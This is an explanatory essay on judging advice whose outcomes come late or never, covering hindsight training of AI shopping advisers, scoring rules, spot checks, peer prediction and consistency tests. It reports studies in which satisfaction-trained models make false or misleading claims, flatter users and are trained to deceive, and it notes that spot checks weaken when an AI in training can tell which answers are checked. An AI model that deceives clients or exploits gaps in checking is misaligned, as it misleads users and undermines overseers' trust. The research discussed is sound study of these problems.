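Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the advisers in ten shopping scenarios. Half used an adviser trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Everyone rated the adviser after deciding. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. After that, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

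| Measure | Adviser trained on immediate feedback | Adviser trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people learned the outcome, their ratings of the two advisers differed by 0.05, which is well within what chance would produce in groups of 100. The difference in actual benefit was large. People's immediate satisfaction with the adviser trained on immediate feedback also had no significant correlation with how well those people had done.

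The participants weren't spending their own money, and they chose from a few fixed questions with prepared answers. Real shoppers might ask harder questions or read the specifications. The experiment is still strong evidence about immediate ratings, because the ratings failed even on the simple question of whether a product has a feature.

### False claims after training for satisfaction

An adviser might make more false claims because training has made it worse at judging the facts, or because it no longer bases its claims on them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), by many of the same researchers, examines these possibilities. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without regard for whether it is true.

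Liang and colleagues made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. The versions differed only in whether the adviser's information about the cheapest product showed that it had the required feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or didn't mention the feature. The table shows how often the adviser, based on the small model Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had the feature.

| The adviser's information | Before training on satisfaction | After training on satisfaction |
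|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three situations are equally common, a client who heard such a claim before the training could be 73% sure that the adviser had information to support it. After the training, she could be only 39% sure, barely more than the 33% she could assume without asking the adviser.

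The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the feature, recorded the probability it gave to each answer, and measured how closely its claims to customers followed these probabilities. Their index reaches 1 when the claims and probabilities are unrelated, and it rose by about 0.29 after the training. The probabilities did not become much less accurate, so the training seems to have changed what the model told customers more than its ability to judge the facts.

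Misleading statements that are literally true also became more common and more harmful. An example is praising a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risk. Replies containing such statements were associated with a fall in the customer's benefit of 0.49 before the training and 0.89 after it. These figures are less certain because an AI judge decided which statements were misleading, and the people who checked its judgements often disagreed with one another.

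Both experiments used small models trained on little besides customer satisfaction, so their rates of false claims are a poor guide to commercial systems, which developers also train in many other ways. But larger models also tend to please. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes research in *Science* in which chatbots tended to agree with people who asked for personal advice, even when those people described harmful or illegal behaviour. This fits the explanation that systems learn to please from immediate ratings, but doesn't prove it, because they could also have learned to agree from the text they were first trained on.

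### Whether simulated outcomes are good enough

Hindsight training uses a simulated outcome because developers can't wait years for the real one. An inaccurate simulation can make the ratings less accurate, but Liang and colleagues argue that it still removes the reward for misleading the client, as long as it doesn't depend on what the adviser told her. For example, if the adviser falsely says a television is 8K, the simulation still shows the client that it isn't.

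They tested this by replacing the large model that simulated the outcomes with the much smaller model they were training. The customer's benefit fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

Simulating outcomes works well for shopping, where the simulation mostly has to report a feature that is already in a table, but a simulation of a career has to predict something nobody knows. If a simulation wrongly assumes that hybrid cars never need repairs, the training will reward advisers for recommending hybrids too often, even though nobody has an incentive to deceive the client.

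The simulation also has to cover a long enough period. Liang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, ratings get closer to the ideal as the simulated period grows. If a client values each year of a forty-year career 3% less than the year before, the first five years account for only about a fifth of the total value, so ratings after five simulated years would leave out most of what the client cares about.

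Partial hindsight doesn't supply the missing comparison either. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The adviser trained with partial hindsight told her that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. She bought the $950 model and would have found that its racks were adjustable, so the outcome gave her no reason to complain. Training could penalise the false claim if the customer also learned about the options she turned down, which is possible in a simulated shop but usually not in real life.

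### Ratings after a lucky or unlucky result

Clients often rate an adviser after seeing a result, and they may credit or blame the adviser for luck. *Uncertainty and reputation effects in credence goods markets* (Schniter, Tracy and Zíka, 2021) reports an online experiment on this, in which 297 people played experts and 324 played buyers.

Half of the buyers in each round needed an expensive service and the rest needed only a cheap one, but none knew which they needed. An expert received a test result, recommended a service, and earned more if the buyer chose the expensive one. In some versions, buyers could rate themselves satisfied, neutral or unsatisfied with an expert, and that expert's next buyer saw the latest rating.

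When tests were always right and services always worked, a buyer could tell from her payment whether she had bought a needlessly expensive service. Buyers who had followed advice to buy one were 71 percentage points more likely to give the lowest rating than buyers who had received honest advice.

Schniter and colleagues then made the test right only 75% of the time. Buyers who had bought an expensive service they didn't need now chose "satisfied" more often than any other rating. This leniency was reasonable because about three quarters of the needless recommendations came from honest experts. In the version with ratings, about 8% of experts recommended the expensive service when the test showed a low need. The other 92% would still give a low-need buyer the wrong recommendation a quarter of the time, because the test was wrong.

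In another version, the test was always right, but the services worked only two thirds of the time. Buyers were about 59 percentage points less likely to be satisfied when a service failed, although failures were random and unrelated to the expert's honesty. They clearly blamed experts when the expensive service failed, but not when they had followed advice to use the cheap one and it failed. An expert may therefore avoid blame for bad luck by recommending the cheap service.

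Ratings reduced the average share of experts who made dishonest recommendations from about 15% to about 7%. But they didn't make buyers and experts better off overall when there was uncertainty. Schniter and colleagues also conclude that uncertainty made experts more honest. That conclusion is much less certain, because the differences in their preliminary working paper are small enough to be due to chance.

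### When an early result can stand in for a later one

Even an early result that luck hardly affects may predict the final one poorly. Suppose researchers have only three months to compare how two diets affect the risk of a heart attack over twenty years. Old records show that 8% of people who lost at least 5 kilograms in three months later had a heart attack, compared with 10% of everyone else. If 60% of people on diet A and 30% of people on diet B lose that much, the researchers would predict heart attacks in 8.8% of the diet A group and 9.4% of the diet B group.

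The prediction holds only if two people who lose the same amount of weight have the same later risk, whichever diet they followed. If diet A also contains enough salt to add one percentage point to everyone's risk, its true rate is 9.8%, making it the worse diet even though it still looks better after three months.

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang state this condition in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). Once a person's early results are known, knowing which treatment she received must not improve the prediction of her final result. The link between early and final results must also be the same in the old records as in the new group, so the records may mislead if heart treatment has improved since they were made.

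A single early result rarely meets the condition, so Athey and her colleagues combine several into one prediction, the surrogate index. They tested the method on a Californian programme that helped people find work. Using employment over the first year and a half, they estimated the programme's effect over nine years fairly accurately. They could confirm this only because the nine-year results already existed. A new kind of career advice might help people find a first job quickly but steer them into work with poor prospects, and the same early figures would then overstate its long-term benefit.

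Doctors learned from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) how badly an early indicator can fail. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. The trial's organisers first gave patients the drugs, then took those whose extra beats subsided and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. In results for two of the drugs, published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on a drug died over an average follow-up of about ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

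The drugs affected the heartbeat as doctors expected, but they must also have increased the risk of death in some other way. A doctor who judged the treatment by heart recordings would at first have counted it as a success in all these patients. More recordings would not have corrected the mistake, because they accurately measured the heartbeat but not the risk of death.

### Relief that hides harm

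The doctors who prescribed those drugs believed they helped. An adviser may also choose something that only looks effective. *Addictive Treatment* (Jelnov, 2025) models this with a client who may visit the same expert twice. Its main example is a doctor who can't find a safe painkiller and prescribes a higher dose of a less effective drug, which relieves the pain but may be addictive.

In the model, a competent expert's treatment usually works. An incompetent expert can either try an honest treatment, which rarely works, or give one that always seems to work at first but harms the client if they return for more treatment. The client sees the harm only after the second visit, too late to affect the expert's reputation.

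With one set of Jelnov's numbers, the client starts 40% sure that the expert is competent. An honest treatment works 90% of the time when the expert is competent and 15% of the time when the expert is incompetent. The table shows the client's confidence in the expert after the first visit.

| First result | If incompetent experts are honest | If incompetent experts always fake relief |
|---|---|---|
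| The treatment seems to work | 80% | 37.5% |
| The treatment fails | 7% | 100% |

If incompetent experts always fake relief, success slightly lowers the client's confidence, because incompetent experts always produce it and competent ones sometimes don't. Failure therefore proves that the expert is competent. At some prices, the client returns after any first result, whereas without the faking he would return only after a success.

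Jelnov also finds that faking can make clients and experts better off overall. In this example, relief is worth 3.5 to the client, whether real or fake, and the later harm takes away only 0.7, so he gains even from fake relief. The result would not apply to a drug like those in CAST, where the hidden harm was death. The lesson about failure may not hold with more visits either. Jelnov notes that an incompetent expert would then have to fail occasionally to look competent, so an occasional failure would no longer prove anything.

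In the model, the client knows how often incompetent experts cheat. A real client usually doesn't, so she can't calculate how much to discount early relief. But she can ask whether a bad adviser could easily have produced the same early result. A garage can probably stop a car's warning light from coming on without repairing the fault, so a light that stays off is weak evidence of a good repair.

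### Following people after they take an AI's advice

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people later how they are. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, did this for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. They recruited 2,302 people representative of the British population and had each talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies and interests. About 95% answered questions again two to three weeks later.

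Of those who had discussed a problem with GPT-4o, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. When conversations are classified by what people actually discussed, the share was higher for health (73.0%) than for careers (64.8%). Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. In half of the advice conversations, GPT-4o also had personal information about the participant, which raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

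The advice also looked safe. An automatic filter checked every reply, and a manual review of those it flagged found only 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful. But people who had received advice on a problem were no better off weeks later than those who had talked about hobbies. The personal advice temporarily lowered well-being, though people whose adviser had their personal information reported higher well-being than those whose adviser didn't.

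Because participants were assigned at random, those who talked about hobbies show roughly how the others would have felt without advice on their problem. Comparing the two groups therefore gives much better evidence of whether the advice helped than asking satisfied users does. But the comparison doesn't show that the advice was useless.

The control group also received advice, and 59.5% of its members said they had followed some, presumably about their hobbies. The share in the advice group was only 16 percentage points higher. If following advice helped everyone equally, the difference in outcomes between the groups would therefore be only about a sixth of the benefit of following advice. Advice on a serious problem should matter more than advice on a hobby, so the comparison probably understates the benefit by less than that.

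General well-being is also an imprecise measure of whether advice was good. Someone may take good advice on back pain and feel no happier overall because she has had a bad week at work. Two or three weeks is long enough to find out whether she slept better, but not whether she should have changed careers, so for much of the advice the trial measured an early result.

Longer follow-ups lose more people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and followed up about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey. The researchers applied a statistical correction for the dropouts, but that can't replace random assignment. The study didn't assign people to use the service, so those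 who were becoming lonelier may have used it more. The survey also concerned companionship, which may affect people differently from advice.

A similar trial would be easier for car advice, because clients can report their costs instead of their mood. Suppose a company randomly assigns each client to one of two AI advisers and collects everyone's fuel and repair receipts a year later. If the standard deviation of yearly costs between drivers is €900, the company would need about 650 clients per adviser for an average difference of €100 to be twice its standard error. Clients would not need to know what another car would have cost them. To compare the advisers on how much value the cars lose, the company would have to wait until clients sold them or rely on used-car prices as an early indicator.

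## Scoring advice when the outcome is late or never known

A company that collects its clients' receipts after a year can score its advisers on their predictions. It has to choose the scoring rule carefully, because some rules reward exaggeration.

### The Brier score

Suppose an adviser gives a probability *f* that a car will need a major repair within a year. His Brier score is (*f* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the car needs the repair and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If he says 90%, he scores 0.01 when the repair happens and 0.81 when it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

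If he really believes that the probability is *p*, the score he should expect is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

He can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if he states what he believes. An adviser who believes 70% expects to score 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by saying 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if an adviser gets his best expected score by stating his true belief. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score, because the same adviser would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so he would do best to claim certainty.

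The Brier score also rewards knowledge, which calibration alone doesn't measure. In the earlier rain example, both forecasters were perfectly calibrated, but the one who said "30%" every morning scored 0.21 and the better-informed one scored 0.09 (lower is better).

Even a proper scoring rule fails if the adviser doesn't expect to collect his reward. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm will pay the adviser afterwards, he does best to say zero, because a bankrupt firm won't pay him whatever he answered.

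### Forecasts over decades

Hardly anyone has scored forecasts over periods as long as a pension or a career. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports one exception. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in world politics how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. He also asked the 1997 group how likely various borders were to change. The last outcomes became known in 2022.

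On nuclear weapons, specialists in the subject averaged a Brier score of 0.034, and the other forecasters 0.057. The specialists clearly beat a rule that gave every country the average rate of change, even though the rule used the true rate, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups beat the rule there too.

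Accuracy declined with time but did not disappear. For the nuclear forecasts, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* also reports the chance that a country that changed had received a higher probability than one that didn't. Guessing would give 0.5. Over 25 years, specialists reached 0.97 and generalists 0.89.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers, and the groups were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. The study shows that some 25-year forecasts contain real information, and that specialist knowledge helps on some subjects and not on others. It doesn't show whether specialist knowledge helps with pensions or careers.

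Most old forecasts can't be scored even now. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, found that many were too vague to judge, and notes that the agency that measured the relevant quantity may have stopped. An adviser can avoid vagueness by naming a number, a date and a source of data. But a client choosing an adviser today can't use a score that won't be available for 25 years.

### Spot checks

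Some answers can be checked now, but only at a high price, for instance by paying a second expert to repeat the analysis. The client doesn't need to check them all. Suppose careful work on an answer costs the adviser effort worth €20. The client checks each answer with probability *p*, and imposes a penalty *F* if she finds that he was careless. By being careless he saves €20 and expects to lose *p* × *F*, so he does better to be careful if

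*p* × *F* > 20.

With a 5% chance of a check, the penalty must exceed €400. With a 1% chance, it must exceed €2,000.

This assumes that careless work always fails a check and careful work never does. If careful answers fail 10% of the time and careless ones 40%, carelessness raises the chance of failing a check by only 30 percentage points. At a 5% check rate, the penalty must then exceed about €1,333.

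The checks stop working if the adviser knows which answers the client will check, because *p* is then zero for the others and no penalty is large enough to make him careful with them. Partial knowledge also weakens the checks. Suppose he can sort his answers into two equal groups, with a 9% chance of a check in one and 1% in the other. The average is still 5%, but a penalty of €450 now makes him careful only in the first group, since the second would need one above €2,000. The same applies to an AI system in training if the answers that developers check look different from the rest.

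Clients often can't impose large penalties. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that payments can't be negative in most real applications. The client can instead pay a bonus of slightly more than €400 for each checked answer that passes. This gives the adviser the same reason to be careful as a penalty would, and it costs the client an average of just over €20 per answer.

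### Spot checks against comparison with peers

A client who can make only a few checks might also compare advisers with one another. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied this idea with students who grade each other's essays. A teaching assistant grades a few essays, and students earn a reward for matching those grades. On the remaining essays, the teacher can either give a flat reward or reward students for agreeing with their classmates. Gao and colleagues proved that, in their model, none of the comparison methods they examined needs fewer checks than the flat reward.

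The reason is that students can agree without reading, by all judging an essay by its length. Suppose half the essays deserve a pass, reading one takes effort worth 20 points, and a matching grade earns 400. A student who reads matches the assistant's grade 80% of the time, and one who judges by length matches it 50% of the time. If the teacher gives a flat reward for unchecked essays, reading gains a student 120 points on each checked essay, so she will read if the assistant checks more than 17% of all essays. If the teacher instead rewards agreement with classmates on unchecked essays, and her classmates all judge by length, a student who reads will agree with them only half the time. She then loses an average of 200 points on each unchecked essay, so she will read only if the assistant checks at least 69% of all essays.

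Xu and colleagues reply that the result depends on restrictive assumptions. Gao and colleagues fixed the size of the rewards, but a teacher can always make do with fewer checks by offering larger rewards. They also assumed that students who make no effort agree perfectly with each other. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, careless workers had no way to guarantee agreement, and the best performers earned the most. Under these conditions, some comparison methods motivated workers about as well as checking at least half of the answers. The methods did much worse when the other workers made little effort, because agreeing with a careless worker is mostly luck.

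So the dispute depends on whether advisers have an easy clue they can agree on. Xu and colleagues accept that they often do, citing people who rate AI answers. A rater can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative much faster than whether it is true. Developers who reward raters for agreeing may therefore teach an AI system to sound authoritative.

### Choosing at random in a few cases

An organisation that makes the same kind of decision many times can learn how the rejected option would have turned out by sometimes choosing at random. A spot check by a second expert doesn't show this. Suppose an adviser recommends car model A for all 2,000 drivers in a company. The company follows the advice for most of them but tosses a coin for one driver in ten, so about 100 drivers get model B. Since chance selected them, they resemble the others in mileage, driving style and anything else nobody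 recorded. If yearly costs have a standard deviation of €900, the standard error of the difference between the models is about €92, small enough to reveal a difference of €200. If model A does save €200 a year, the experiment costs the company an average of €10 per driver a year.

Random choice also gives the adviser a reason to be honest about both cars. If he earns a commission on model A, he may predict that model B would cost €1,500 a year when he really expects €900. If nobody buys model B, nobody can catch him. But if each driver has a 5% chance of getting model B, the company can score his forecast for it whenever a driver gets one, and multiply that score by 20. On average, lying then hurts his score as much as it would if every driver got model B.

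Even honest forecasts for two options can mislead if the choice between them isn't random. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a government mask requirement. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still forecast more deaths with the requirement, because he expects governments to require masks when the epidemic is bad. Deciding by coin toss whether to require masks would remove this link between the requirement and the severity of the epidemic.

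But few people would let a coin choose their career, and those who did would still have to wait years for the result.

### Peer prediction

If nobody can check any answer, advisers can only be scored against one another. The simplest method is to pay them whenever they agree, but this discourages them from sharing what only they know. Lehmann gives the example of a game in which two players earn a reward if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write just "lynx", because the other player probably won't know which kind it is.

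Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). It treats each report as a forecast of what somebody else will report. Suppose one used car in ten is faulty, and two mechanics separately inspect the same car. Each mechanic notices a problem in 80% of faulty cars and wrongly thinks he has found one in 20% of sound cars.

1. Before inspecting the car, each mechanic should expect the other to report a problem with probability 26%.
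2. If he finds a problem himself, Bayes' rule raises this to 38%. If he finds none, it falls to 22%.
3. He reports "problem" or "no problem", and the client converts his report into the matching forecast, 38% or 22%.
4. She gives that forecast a Brier score, using the other mechanic's report as the outcome.

A mechanic who has found a problem knows that the other mechanic will probably disagree, so he would say "no problem" if the client simply paid for agreement. Under peer prediction, he expects a score of 0.237 for telling the truth and 0.265 for lying, and lower scores are better. A mechanic who has found nothing expects 0.169 for telling the truth and 0.198 for lying. Honesty is therefore best in both cases, provided the other mechanic is honest. The client must also know how common faults are and how reliable the mechanics are, which she often won't.

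The mechanics can score even better by agreeing never to look at the car. If both always report "no problem", each scores 0.047, compared with an average of 0.187 for honest work (lower is better).

Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which people played a simple peer prediction game many times. They quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, and were less truthful than people who received a fixed fee. The conditions favoured the fixed fee, because honesty took no effort and the players had many rounds in which to learn to coordinate. But advisers who work together for years also have many chances to learn this.

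### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) describes a scoring method that doesn't require the client to know the probabilities. Each adviser answers the question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Advisers earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that is more common than the group predicted. The points for an answer are the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares.

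Suppose a large group of mechanics inspects a faulty car. About 80% report a problem, but the group's average prediction is only about 34%, because each mechanic remembers that most cars are sound. The answer "problem" is therefore more common than predicted, and it scores ln(0.80/0.34), or about 0.85. If the car is sound, 20% report a problem and the group predicts about 24%, so the same answer scores about −0.19. A mechanic who has found a problem thinks there is a 31% chance that the car is faulty, and he expects most of his colleagues to disagree with him. He should still expect to gain about 0.13 by reporting the problem and to lose about 0.31 by denying it.

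The same idea can sometimes correct a popular mistake. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know better also know that the mistake is common, so they predict that most people will say yes. "No" then turns out more popular than the group predicted, even if "yes" wins the vote. This method fails if nobody knows the truth, or if those who know it don't realise that others don't.

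Most experiments haven't really tested the truth serum. Lehmann found that researchers usually told participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the formula. Hearing this does seem to make people more honest. In one experiment, people who had to hand over the money gave 44% of their earnings to charity. People who only imagined donating said they would give 77%, but those who had also been told that honesty would earn the most said 47%. The result might have been the same if the researchers had paid everyone at random. The statement is also not strictly true, because honesty earns the most only if the other participants are honest and the method's other assumptions hold.

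### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues use a simpler rule that forecasters can understand. They recruit people who have been accurate on questions with known answers, divide them into two groups, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the other group to be careful and unbiased, his best prediction of its median is his own best estimate of the truth.

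In a June 2021 experiment, 1,284 people made forecasts on ten questions that would be settled by the end of the month, on topics such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group could win a prize for accuracy, measured by the Brier score. Another could win it for coming close to the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A control group entered a random draw.

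| What earned the prize | Typical error of the central forecast | Typical error of the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |

Lower scores are better, and zero is the control group's average. People who tried to match the superforecasters made central forecasts about as good as people who tried to match the outcome, but did slightly worse when they also had to say how uncertain they were.

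The experiment is good evidence that people work as hard to predict respected forecasters as to predict events. It is weaker evidence for the method, because the participants predicted a panel of known experts rather than a group like their own, and the questions were about the next few weeks. Karger and colleagues also had two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimate how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams gave relatively similar answers, but nobody can observe the deaths under policies that governments didn't adopt, so the agreement doesn't show that the teams were right.

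Karger and colleagues discuss how forecasters might avoid doing research. For example, three people might be asked to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero, or all repeat the first figure they find online. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the research, and expects research to lead to the same answer, the other two can win only by doing it too.

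An expert may still leave out something he alone knows, because he doubts that the other group will take it into account. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. Large teams don't help with knowledge that really is rare.

### Self-resolving markets

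Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let forecasters learn from one another. A market of this kind works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and states a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.
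4. Everyone else earns or loses money according to whether they moved the forecast towards the final one.

Suppose the question is whether model A will need fewer repairs than model B over ten years. The forecast stands at 50%, an adviser raises it to 70%, and the market later closes at 80%. He earns 0.8 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.17. If the market closes at 40%, he loses about 0.17. If he leaves the forecast at 50%, he earns nothing.

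The last forecaster's estimate is used in place of the true outcome because she has seen all the earlier forecasts. An adviser might try to mislead her, but several people with information of their own will forecast between them, and their forecasts will outweigh his. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that in this arrangement an adviser does best by forecasting honestly if the others do too. If everyone repeats the same number, the scored forecasters all earn zero because none of them has improved on the previous forecast.

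The proof assumes that forecasters reason perfectly, start from the same beliefs, and each bring separate information. It leaves out the effort or expense of finding that information. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the market on people when they wrote the paper, and they call such tests the most important next step.

### When advisers share a mistake

The main objection to all four methods is that advisers can score well by being wrong together. The table shows the conditions each method needs to prevent advisers from gaining by coordinating.

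| Method | Whom the adviser has to predict | What prevents coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | One other adviser | The other adviser is honest, and they can't agree on an easier signal |
| Truth serum | A large group | Most of the group answer honestly |
| Reciprocal scoring | The median of another group | The groups are separate, and some members are known to work hard |
| Self-resolving market | The last forecaster | Later forecasters bring new information and report it honestly |

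These conditions deal with laziness and collusion, but not with an honest mistake that everyone makes. If all the mechanics rely on a repair register that mixes up two engines, they will agree about which car is more reliable, predict one another accurately and collect their rewards. The truth serum can sometimes reveal a minority who know better, but only if there is one. Otherwise somebody has to bring in outside evidence, as a spot check does. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend these methods for use in science, policy or business.

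### Language models as the advisers

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI systems, which can be scored on thousands of answers, even under complicated rules. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Tianyi Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen score a model's answer by how much it helps a second, weaker model predict other models' answers. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to be deceptive, then retrained it with this score as the reward. The retraining restored most of the truthfulness it had lost, even when the model used to compute the score was about 60 times smaller. When small models instead judged answers directly, much larger deceptive models fooled them so often that their judgments were less accurate than guessing.

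That is encouraging for clients who know less than their advisers. But the researchers could measure success only because they used questions with known answers. Different AI systems have also learned from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes that comparing them would not reveal.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, uses agreement among a single model's answers. The method searches for a logically consistent set of answers that the model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On tests of mathematics and common misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. It failed when the goal was to teach an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, which the model had no basis for inferring. A method like this can draw out what a model has already learned, but it can't reveal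 what a particular client wants from a car.

### Consistency

A client can find some mistakes without consulting a second adviser or waiting for the outcome. Suppose an adviser says there is a 70% chance that car A will cost less than car B, and later says there is a 60% chance that car B will cost less than car A. The two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one is wrong.

She could make money from him. If he believes both figures, he should be willing to pay €70 for a ticket that pays €100 if car A costs less, and €60 for one that pays €100 if car B does. She sells him both for €130 and pays out at most €100. The Brier score also penalises him. If he lowered his forecasts to 55% and 45%, his two scores would total 0.045 less, whichever car turned out cheaper.

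Forecasts over different periods must also be consistent with each other. If a car has a 5% chance of a major breakdown each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in eight years is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Tetlock and colleagues describe two tempting shortcuts. Adding the yearly risks gives 40%, which is too high, and averaging them gives 5%, which is far too low. An adviser who gives 5% for both one year and eight years must either have averaged the yearly risks or believe that the car can break down only in its first year.

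Such checks suit AI systems well, because a program can generate related questions in bulk. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) found that GPT-4 contradicted itself in its forecasts. For example, it predicted slower world records for some later years than for earlier ones, although a record can only improve. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) introduced an automatic test that measures how much a trader could earn from a model's contradictions. Models that did better on this test also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

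This makes consistency a useful early indicator for forecasts that nobody can score yet, but like other early indicators, it can mislead. An adviser who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never contradicts himself about which of two cars is cheaper, but tells the client nothing. One who wrongly believes that all hybrids are unreliable can give repair forecasts that are perfectly consistent with each other but all overestimates.

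The link between consistency and accuracy may also depend on how a model became consistent. When researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on forecasting questions with known answers, its long-term forecasts also became much more consistent. That is a good sign because the training rewarded accuracy. If developers rewarded consistency alone, a model could get the highest score by making its other forecasts consistent with an initial wrong one.

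## Judging the reasoning instead of the outcome

Even a client who sees the outcome can misjudge the advice, because good decisions can turn out badly and bad ones well. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested how well people judge a decision separately from its outcome. They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition could expect to live to 65. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate.

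Students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average if they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 if they read that the man had died. The physician had the same information in both versions. If survivors live to 70 on average, the operation offered about 13.8 more years (92% of 15), compared with 10 without it, so the odds favoured operating even in the version where the man died.

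Each student rated both versions, and many said they remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one version, and found a larger effect. The effect appeared even among people who said outcomes should not count.

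The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than they did. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice of the gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Even a client who learned how the rejected option would have turned out could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from it.

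Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be useful evidence. If a client doesn't know what her adviser knew, a bad result is some evidence that he overlooked something, and a series of results can teach her the odds. But if she already knows everything he knew, the result shouldn't affect her judgment of his decision.

### What the client can judge instead

A client who cannot check the outcome can still ask whether the evidence is sound, whether the recommendation follows from it, and whether the recommendation fits what she wants. For a pension, the evidence might be fees and past returns, which the adviser would use to estimate a range of retirement incomes. Whether the recommendation fits would depend on how well she could cope with the lowest income in that range.

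Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, separates two questions about an AI system that decides which insurance claims need a specialist. One is whether its choices match the outcomes or experts' labels. The other is whether it combines probabilities, consequences and preferences in the way a stated standard requires. A tester can test the second without knowing any outcomes, by changing the inputs and seeing how the choices change. If a driver tells her adviser that she drives 5,000 kilometres a year instead of 30,000, the case for the more economical car should weaken. If he argues for it just as strongly, he probably isn't using the distance. Like a consistency check, this test can expose a fault but can't show that his figures are right.

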